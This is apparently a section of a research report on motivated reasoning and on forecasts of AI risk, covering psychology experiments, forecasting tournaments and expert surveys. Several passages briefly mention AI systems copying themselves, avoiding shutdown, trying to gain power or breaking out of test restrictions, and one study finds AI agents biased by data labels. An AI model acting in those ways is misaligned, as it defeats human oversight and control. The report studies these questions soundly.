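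Someone who thinks the truth is equally likely to be higher or lower than her guess should expect a truthful source and a lying source to say "higher" equally often. She should therefore think the source equally likely to be truthful whether it says "higher" or "lower". But people trusted the source more when the message suited their politics, on subjects including crime, immigration, gun laws and climate change. Differences in earlier beliefs can't easily explain this, because each message was relative to the person's own guess. The design does depend on people choosing that guess carefully. Someone who says 40 but thinks the truth is probably above 40 has a good reason to trust a message saying "higher".

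Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, test for motives by varying the order in which people receive information. A Bayesian should reach the same conclusion whether she first learns that her party supports a proposal or first reads the arguments about it. If she learns of her party's support first and this gives her a motive, she may read the arguments differently, and her final opinion will then depend on the order. Researchers don't need to know her initial beliefs to use this test, but it can miss a motive that was already strong before the experiment.

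### Ability

Intelligent people might be better at correcting their biases, or better at defending them. In a well-known experiment first circulated in 2013, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results and asked what it showed. For some people, the table was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
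| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but the cream appears to work because 223 is the largest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that those who used the cream did worse. For other participants, the same figures described crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. In the handgun version, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with 25 points for less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy, suggesting that people use their skill with numbers mainly when they dislike the obvious answer.

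The claim that ability makes the bias worse has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat the experiment, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) tested the claim in a large, representative American sample. Neither team found that more numerate people were more biased. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* distinguishes errors that favour a person's own side from errors in any direction. It reports moderate evidence that numeracy was unrelated to the first kind and very strong evidence that numerate people made smaller errors overall.

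*Bayesian or biased?* also reports that the beliefs of more analytic people ended up closer to what the rules of probability require after they read political information. Able people may have seemed more partisan because they rely more on what they already know. *Reasoning about climate change* reports that the link between cognitive sophistication and partisan bias disappeared once researchers accounted for people's earlier beliefs about climate change.

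Taber and Lodge found more bias among their most knowledgeable students, but political knowledge isn't the same as skill with numbers, and each of these groups had only about 20 students. The knowledgeable students had also heard more counterarguments before, so they had more to write down. Overall, ability seems to help people get the answer right but to have little effect on which side their remaining errors favour. Cleverness is therefore not a reason to expect AI researchers to be either free of motivated reasoning or especially prone to it.

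### Paying people to be right

Americans' answers to factual questions often follow party lines. For instance, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that unemployment rose under a Democratic president. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) offered some people small payments for correct answers to such questions, which cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When they also paid people a smaller amount for saying "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. Many people had apparently given answers they didn't believe in order to support their party, or had guessed in its favour.

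Other researchers have found smaller effects from payment. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) found that substantial differences between the parties remained when people could earn money for accuracy. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) paid people for correctly judging whether news headlines were true, which reduced partisan bias by about 30%. The questions, payments and participants varied, so these studies don't give a single figure for how much of a partisan gap is sincere.

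If a gap disappears when people are paid, its exact cause is still unclear. People may have been misreporting their opinions, and payment gave them a reason to stop. Or they may have been reasoning carelessly or from a motive, and payment gave them a reason to think harder. If the gap survives payment, it may come from motivated reasoning that money can't overcome, or from honest differences in what people have read.

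Some statements about AI may also be a kind of cheering. A person who says the chance of doom is 99% might mean "this is terrible and someone should stop it", and one who says it is zero might mean "I am not one of those people". Paying people for correct answers could reveal this, but only on questions that will be settled soon, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by December.

### Fear and hope

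A conclusion about AI may be unwelcome because it contradicts someone's opinions or because it implies that her life is in danger. In experiments published in 2024, Jan Engelmann and colleagues used electric shocks to test whether fear leads people to believe what they would like to be true. They briefly showed participants one of two patterns, such as stripes leaning left or right, and asked which it was. One of the patterns meant that a shock might follow. Participants were worse at recognising that pattern, even though they earned money for correct answers and a wrong answer did nothing to prevent a shock.

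Participants made more of these mistakes when the patterns were harder to tell apart, as the amplification explanation predicts. Larger rewards for accuracy made little difference unless they could also gather more evidence. When the experimenters replaced the threat with the chance of something good, participants did not show wishful thinking. So at least in these experiments, wishful thinking seemed to come more from avoiding fear than from seeking pleasure.

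Studies of people's expectations about their own lives are more disputed. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates her chance of suffering a misfortune such as burglary, learns how common it is, and estimates again. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* reports larger changes after good news than after bad news, even after allowing for people's earlier estimates. Critics led by Punit Shah had argued that this pattern could arise without optimism, because an unbiased person may have reason to change her estimate by different amounts after good and bad news. The study therefore compared participants with simulated Bayesians given the same news, and found the optimistic pattern only in the participants. Some of Shah's simulations had given different results, so part of the disagreement is about how an unbiased person would behave.

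In other circumstances, people give bad news more weight than good. Daniel Fessler and colleagues (2014) found that people more readily believed claims about hazards than claims about benefits. Benjamin Hilbig (2009) found that a statistic can seem truer when it is framed negatively, for example as the share of marriages that fail rather than the share that last. A smoke alarm that sometimes goes off for burnt toast is better than one that misses a fire. It can likewise make sense to act on unlikely threats, but acting on a 1% risk is no reason to think the risk is 10%.

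Whether people can do anything about a danger may affect how they judge it. The participant waiting for a shock couldn't avoid it, whereas someone who hears that a food is poisonous can stop eating it. If helplessness makes comforting beliefs attractive, ordinary people might underestimate the danger from AI because they have no control over it, while people who work on reducing the danger might overestimate it. The experiments described here did not test this directly.

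Good news also doesn't always lead people to deceive themselves. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Thaler used his message experiment with questions on topics like infant mortality and cancer survival, where nearly everyone would prefer one answer but nobody's politics or self-esteem depends on it. The more than 1,500 participants trusted good and bad news equally. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a bias even a third as large as the one he had found on politics and on how people rated their own performance.

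This makes it less convincing that people reject arguments about AI risk simply to protect themselves from a frightening thought. They may not need that protection if danger to humanity feels as distant to them as infant mortality in another country. They might need it when the danger feels personal, or when changing their minds would embarrass them in front of friends. Carlsmith's lack of feeling about AI could then have weakened one motive for rejecting the argument, even as it made the conclusion harder to believe.

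### A month's income for the right answer

Economists have often suggested that people would avoid the errors psychologists find if the stakes were high enough. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two questions of a different kind with a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than the typical participant's monthly income. The researchers chose a laboratory that never deceives participants, so the students had good reason to believe they would be paid.

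One question was about breast cancer screening. Of every 1,000 women aged 40, about 10 have breast cancer. Of those 10, 8 test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 women without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has about a 7.8% chance (8/103) of having cancer. People usually give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is. Some students got this problem, or a similar one about car accidents, as abstract percentages, while others got counts of people and a diagram.

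Another task used the four-card puzzle. Students tested a rule about the numbers and colours on cards in the abstract version, and checked whether anyone in a bar was drinking alcohol under age in the familiar one. They also answered questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5 shillings.) The table shows about how many answers were right.

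| Task | Bonus of $1.30 | Bonus of $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38% | 48% |
| Rare events, as percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Rare events, as counts | 25% | 33% |
| Card puzzle, abstract | 19% | 14% |
| Card puzzle, familiar | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the trick questions was larger than chance would easily explain. In a final task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number taken from their year of birth. Raising that number by 10 raised their answers by about 5, whichever bonus they were offered.

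The students tried harder for the larger bonus, taking about 39% longer over each question. But an extra minute was associated with only about one more correct answer in a hundred. Enke and colleagues suggest that more effort can help people reject a tempting first answer, but doesn't give them the right way to look at a difficult problem. They also asked 68 economics researchers and students to predict the results. On average, the predictions were for performance to be about 25% better with the large bonus than with the small one, which was much too optimistic.

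Familiar wording had a much larger effect than money in the card puzzle. Among students with the small bonus, 19% solved the abstract version and 59% solved the one about drinking, which has the same logical structure. This supports part of the special-features case, since abstractness can make an error far more common. But many students failed the familiar version too, which fits amplification better than the idea that abstractness is the whole problem. The two versions also differ in more than abstractness, because the drinking version involves spotting rule-breakers, which people may be especially good at.

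These results support Yudkowsky's claim that high stakes don't cure bias, but give little support to the stronger claim that high stakes make reasoning worse, since the small declines on the abstract tasks could easily be due to chance. Other experimenters have found that large rewards can make people perform worse at tasks such as throwing darts or memorising sequences. But winning a month's income isn't much like learning that everyone might die, and no ethical experiment could make participants believe that their answers would decide whether humanity survives.

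The students also had to answer within an hour or so, without consulting anyone. People who think the stakes of AI are enormous can spend ten years on the subject, read their critics and learn probability theory. The experiment shows that caring more about the answer during one sitting is a poor substitute for such efforts, but it doesn't show that the efforts themselves are useless.

### Unwelcome conclusions on every side

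Almost none of these experiments tested reasoning about AI. They show that motives can affect reasoning about guns, affirmative action and a person's own prospects, and that the effect is usually modest when researchers can isolate it. Applying these findings to AI requires guessing which conclusion each person would rather avoid.

Many people have a motive to reach a particular conclusion about AI risk. An engineer may not want to believe that he is helping to put everyone in danger, and a researcher who has spent years warning about catastrophe may be reluctant to find that the danger was small. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes its author's experience. He put off writing about motivated reasoning because he was afraid of doing it badly and turning readers against a subject he cared about. His motive affected whether he thought about the question at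 all. None of the tests of ratings and estimates would have detected that effect.

The same person can also have opposing motives. Because the engineer builds AI, he might like to think that it is harmless, but he might also like to think that it is dangerously powerful, since this would make his work important. So an observer can't tell which way to correct his estimate just from knowing that he works at an AI company. And if the observer dislikes AI companies, her choice of correction may itself be motivated.

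Researchers could adapt Thaler's method to test for such motives. They could ask AI engineers, safety researchers and sceptics to guess figures with known answers, such as how many times an AI agent broke out of its restrictions in a set of tests. They would then tell each person that the true figure was higher or lower than her guess and ask whether she trusted the source. Adding equally obscure figures about a dull subject, such as sewers, would show whether people are more biased about AI. The experiment would measure motives about facts related to AI risk, though not about the risk itself.

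Giving the question to an AI system may not remove the problem either. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents the same artificial data under different labels. In the medical test, 20,000 records contained evidence that an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labeled as alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "X". The agents were most likely to find harm when the label was alcohol and least likely when it was the vaccine, in line with the beliefs Yang had measured beforehand. Some agents also ran more analyses or chose different methods depending on the label.

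Yang calls this last pattern suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, but defines that as favouring conclusions the agent already believes. In this report's terms, the pattern is evidence of confirmation bias, because nothing in the experiment shows that an agent found any conclusion comfortable or useful. Yang could inspect the commands and analyses behind each answer, but nobody has a comparable record of which arguments a person re-examined, and which she accepted without a second look, over ten years of thinking about AI.

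## Forecasting contests and how the predictions turned out

A forecasting contest supplies part of that missing record, because participants write down their probabilities and reasons before anyone knows what will happen. Organizers can also ask the same people about AI and other subjects under the same rules. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest such contest on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

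### How the tournament worked

The tournament lasted from June to October and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (One overview by the Forecasting Research Institute gives these numbers the other way round, but its own tables count answers from 88 superforecasters.)

The experts had volunteered, and many came from effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to existential risk. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the full results showing that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which could have raised their estimates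 of risk.

Clancy (2023) describes the tournament's stages in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. Then experts discussed their forecasts with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters. Next the institute merged the expert and superforecaster teams, and finally each team saw what the others had predicted and why. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion, and they typically spent dozens of hours in total.

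The institute promised prizes for accurate forecasts on questions that end in 2024 or 2030, and for written explanations that helped others to forecast. Participants could not wait until 2100 to collect a prize, so for later dates the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. This works only if the group is roughly right, because people who correctly predict a mistaken group belief still score well.

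People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. But as the Forecasting Research Institute points out, superforecasters predicted the experts' answers no better than the experts did. They scored higher because they were better at predicting one another's answers, and they are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together. Their high scores are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

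### Estimates for AI and for other threats

The table gives the median answers for events by 2100. Extinction includes any fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
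| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| A natural pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 3.62% | 8.14% |

The experts' figure for nuclear extinction comes from a reader's comment on the announcement. The institute asked about extinction from pathogens only in a separate survey afterwards, because its funders feared that the questions might spread dangerous ideas. In that survey, the superforecasters' median was 0.01% for engineered pathogens and 0.0018% for natural ones. The overview's table of extinction risks leaves out climate change, which the tournament covered through questions about temperatures and clean technology.

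The gap between experts and superforecasters was largest for AI in percentage points, but AI stands out much less when the gap is measured as a ratio. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear weapons. Clancy converted the biotechnology forecasts into yearly risks and calculated that the experts' risk of extinction was about 140 times the superforecasters'. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so much of the disagreement seems to come from a general difference in how people judge catastrophes. But all these subjects involve extreme stakes, so the comparison can't show whether the same people would have disagreed as much about ordinary subjects.

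People find it hard to state very small probabilities on any subject. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the staff. He thought it had probably affected the tournament less, because most experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect would matter. If the wording changed a superforecaster's estimate by only a factor of ten, the change would still be larger than the gap between the two groups on AI.

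### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants could earn money by being persuasive. They say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayesians, but less so if they were subject to confirmation bias that grew stronger for distant dates, when they had less reason to fear an embarrassing result.

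Two findings fit this account. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others would be about the long run. If Karger and colleagues are right, these findings support the general-limits explanation, because the bias grew as feedback became more distant, among forecasts on the same subject.

The first finding doesn't necessarily show faulty reasoning, though, because someone who expects machines to overtake people in the 2040s should give moderate forecasts for 2030 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to excuse, but the mistake was about other people's opinions rather than about AI.

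Some participants blamed the format, for reasons that aren't specific to AI. One said good conversations had often changed their mind, but comment threads perhaps never had. Another took about 90 minutes over a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten most of their reasoning. The team had about a dozen members, most with anonymous usernames. A third participant wondered whether loyalty to a team had made both sides stubborn.

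### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

| Result reached by AI systems | Superforecasters | Experts |
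|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave the four results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. How badly the forecasters did depends on how closely the results were connected. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about one in 500. But language models improving much faster than expected could have produced all four, so the four misses may be little worse than one. If the results were as closely connected as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 2.3%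 for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million, about 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

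AI was hard to forecast, but these results don't show that it was harder than climate technology. The two sets of errors aren't on the same scale, since one consists of low probabilities and the other of wrong quantities, but an error by a factor of 60 is large. Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so a general habit of underestimating change would explain only the AI results. Wishful thinking could explain both, if forecasters hoped for clean energy and feared powerful AI, but nobody measured what they hoped for. The other questions, about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, were easier.

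Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, and no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

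### From test scores to extinction

The most accurate forecasters didn't agree about the long run, so they had no shared view that would deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100.

One reason may be that most of the questions had little to do with what divides people about extinction. A result can show that one forecaster is more accurate than another only if they gave it different probabilities. Suppose Alice puts extinction from AI at 10% and Bob puts it at 0.1%, but both gave a 20% chance that a model would reach a certain score on a mathematics test. If a model reaches that score, their forecasts were equally inaccurate, and the result doesn't show who is right about extinction. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed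 surprisingly often on 45 shorter-term questions.

The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but this is a reason to trust their estimate of the danger only if the two groups disagree about danger mostly because they disagree about speed. In a survey after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who learned that they had been badly wrong about speed would therefore have good reason to worry more, but by their own estimates they would still be less worried than the experts were before making the assumption. To worry much more than that, they would have to change their minds about what AGI would do once it existed.

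### Eight weeks of argument

The institute next ran a smaller project with people chosen because they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. (The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates", in 2025.) Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, and the institute found them through effective altruists and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

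The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's odds therefore went from about 333 times the sceptics' odds to about 208 times. This narrowing may overstate the effect of the discussion, because many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their estimates.

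The participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would be expected to close the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

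An invented example shows why even a good crux can do little to reduce disagreement. Carla puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities, and would raise her estimate to 30% if they did and lower it to 10% if they didn't. Simon puts the risk at 0.12%. He thinks there is a 10% chance that testers will find them, and would raise his estimate to 0.75% if they did and lower it to 0.05% if they didn't. Both sets of estimates are coherent. A positive finding would multiply Simon's estimate by more than six, but it would widen the gap between him and Carla from about 20 percentage points to about 29. A negative finding would narrow the gap to about 10 points because Carla would lower her estimate. On Carla's probabilities, the expected gap after the test is 19.6 points, so she expects the test to bring them almost no closer to agreement.

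The two groups' views also depended on different questions. The concerned participants would learn most from progress, or lack of it, in research on controlling AI. The sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies or from seeing an AI system try to gain power. News that changed one group's views would therefore often leave the other's unchanged. Some popular debates, such as how AI will affect the economy in the next few years, would not change either group's views much.

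The Forecasting Research Institute considered several explanations for the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main one. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

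The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high. Part of the groups' well-known disagreement is therefore about dates and which bad outcomes to count. This still matters, because a government would prepare very differently for a danger in 2045 than for one in 2450.

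The institute also found differences that went beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants compared advanced AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, which has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the summary replied that this might be a consistent outlook or special pleading, depending on whether the concerned participants trust such arguments on every subject or only on AI. Nobody tested this, and the institute asks whether a project on another disputed subject would have gone the same way. Without such a project, the collaboration can't show whether disagreements about AI are unusually hard to resolve by argument.

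It did find one hint of social influence. For both groups, a very informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI. This can be sensible, since a well-informed friend's change of mind is evidence, but it can also mean that everyone is waiting for everyone else. Another reader thought that the concerned group had more to lose by changing its mind, because people who work on AI safety are doing some of the most important work in history if they are right. The superforecasters had no comparable career at stake, though someone known for being level-headed may be reluctant to predict a catastrophe.

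### A panel that answers again and again

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people for forecasts in repeated waves. This lets researchers see who changes their mind and when, instead of comparing different groups of people. The institute reports that the panel includes 76 computer scientists, 41 of them professors. It also includes economists, people who work in industry or policy, and superforecasters.

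The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found that the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies did, but much more than the public. Superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Forecasts did not differ systematically between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. If people's jobs strongly biased their forecasts, we would expect industry and policy professionals to differ. But company leaders may still be biased, since they have more to gain from optimism than other people in industry.

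The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's predictions for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, the institute concluded from new results, including one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters had made the same mistake in 2022. By 2025 they had seen three more years of rapid improvement, but feedback on earlier tests had apparently not been enough to correct their expectations for a new one, though this evidence covers only test scores.

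Forecasts of AGI can't be checked this way yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions an old tendency to place AGI about 15 to 25 years in the future, whenever the forecast is made. The panel's dates are 24 and 21 years away, which fits the pattern. This is a reason to want better evidence than the date itself, though the forecasts could still be right, since a forecast of this kind has to come true eventually if AGI is ever built.

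Even a carefully run panel can include a badly designed question. For one early question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which a published summary wrongly presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A panelist who expects 23% of her colleagues to call progress rapid should answer 23%, even if she is certain that it will be moderate.

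### Older long-range forecasts

Most long-range forecasts are too vague to score, but a few can be scored. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list and found that fewer than half of the innovations had come about in time, though about 80% of those in computers and communications had. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident in general but about right on computing, so computing is not inherently impossible to forecast.

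Computing may have been easier to forecast because its progress was so steady. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-term progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular. It contrasts this with politics, where a long study by Philip Tetlock found that experts' predictions were less accurate than crude extrapolation.

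Tetlock and his colleagues later scored political forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Feedback was slow on both subjects, so expertise can sometimes help even when feedback is poor. But the nuclear specialists could study countries that had already built the weapons, and there are no earlier cases of AGI to learn from.

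### Whether training helps

Training can improve people's forecasts, at least on questions that are soon answered. Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock's team took part in a forecasting contest on world politics run by an American intelligence research agency. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) compared participants who had taken a probability course lasting less than an hour with others who had not. The course taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Over four years, it improved their Brier scores by 6 to 11%. These scores are based on the squared difference between a stated probability and what happened, so zero is perfect and lower is better.

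Choosing good forecasters and combining their forecasts also improves accuracy. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts, a quarter lower than the 0.195 for those of ordinary forecasters. It cautions that superforecasters are a tiny minority of people who had already volunteered to forecast, so their results don't show what training could do for everyone else. Contest questions are also much more clearly defined than most real decisions, because someone else has already worked out what to ask.

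Superforecasters have had more forecasting practice than almost anyone, yet in 2022 they gave only a 2.3% chance to the result AI later achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad. A short course might have helped them trust their first guess less, but it couldn't have told them how fast language models would improve. Researchers could test the effect of training by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a panel, then comparing how much it improved forecasts of AI test scores with how much it improved forecasts of something like the price of hydrogen. If training helped much less with AI, that would suggest that forecasting AI involves some difficulty that general lessons in probability don't address.

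## Surveys of experts and analyses of what they argue

Surveys reach far more experts than forecasting contests, but they get only a few minutes from each, while contests depend on people who will spend dozens of hours on a set of questions. The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016, asking nearly the same questions each time.

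### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asks respondents about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not machines have replaced the workers. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

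A machine that can do every task can do all the tasks in any occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but researchers expect it to come much later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The table shows the year in which each survey's forecast reached 50%.

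| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives both forecast dates and reports that the researchers who ran the survey still don't know why the dates are so far apart. The gap is the smallest so far, but it is about three times the 19 years by which the forecast date for every task has moved since 2016.

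Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi argues that the 2023 dates contradict each other, and quotes the survey team as saying that the difference may be a framing effect, caused by how they asked the questions.

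Asking for years rather than probabilities has a smaller framing effect. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents when a milestone will become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half how likely it is by certain dates. Someone who thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of happening by 2050 should give matching answers to both questions, but the answers generally imply later dates when respondents are asked for probabilities. AI Impacts deals with this by combining the two sets of answers.

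AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. If half the researchers gave a 95% chance by 2047 and the other half gave 5%, the survey would report the same date, even though no researcher put the chance near 50%.

The experts' actual answers varied widely. A reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats the two milestones as one event and puts the median expert's probability at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. A quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Most of this disagreement would remain even if the question were perfectly worded, since researchers also differ widely on much clearer questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions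 a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and a quarter put it at 30% or less.

### Shallow thought or different questions

Respondents may have had good reasons to treat the two milestones differently. Researchers might take "task" to mean the short, self-contained problems used to test AI systems, but take "surgeon" or "teacher" to include everything the job involves, such as calming patients who panic and managing children who won't sit still. The instructions also differed slightly, because only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt scientific progress. The others could allow for a war or a long depression, though they would have to expect a lot of disruption for it to add 69 years.

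The order of the questions probably matters more. Before predicting when machines could do every occupation, people had to predict when they could do certain jobs and name one likely to be among the last. They had just thought about the hardest cases, whereas the people asked about tasks hadn't. The family waiting for a kitchen likewise become less hopeful when they list everything that has to go right. On this account, the later date is the more thoughtful one. But the list of jobs might also have misled people by making them imagine machines taking over one profession after another at the speed of past automation, when a system capable of every task would reach them all at about the same time.

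Most of the researchers surveyed can't have had a settled opinion about when machines will outdo people at everything. Someone who knows that her train leaves at 6:15 gives consistent answers whether she is asked when it leaves or how likely it is to have left by 6:30. The respondents seem to have worked out an answer on the spot, from whatever the question brought to mind. This is a normal way to answer a hard question in a short survey, and it doesn't show that they would reason badly given a week.

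AI Impacts could put both questions to the same people and let them revise their answers. Those who had read the questions differently would be able to explain the gap, while those who hadn't thought it through would move one of their dates by decades. To help test whether the gap comes from special features of AI, researchers could ask a similar pair of questions about a more ordinary subject. For example, they could ask engineers when electric motors will be better and cheaper than diesel engines for every use, and when they will be better and cheaper in every kind of machine. If the answers were just as far apart, the wording effect would have little to do with AI.

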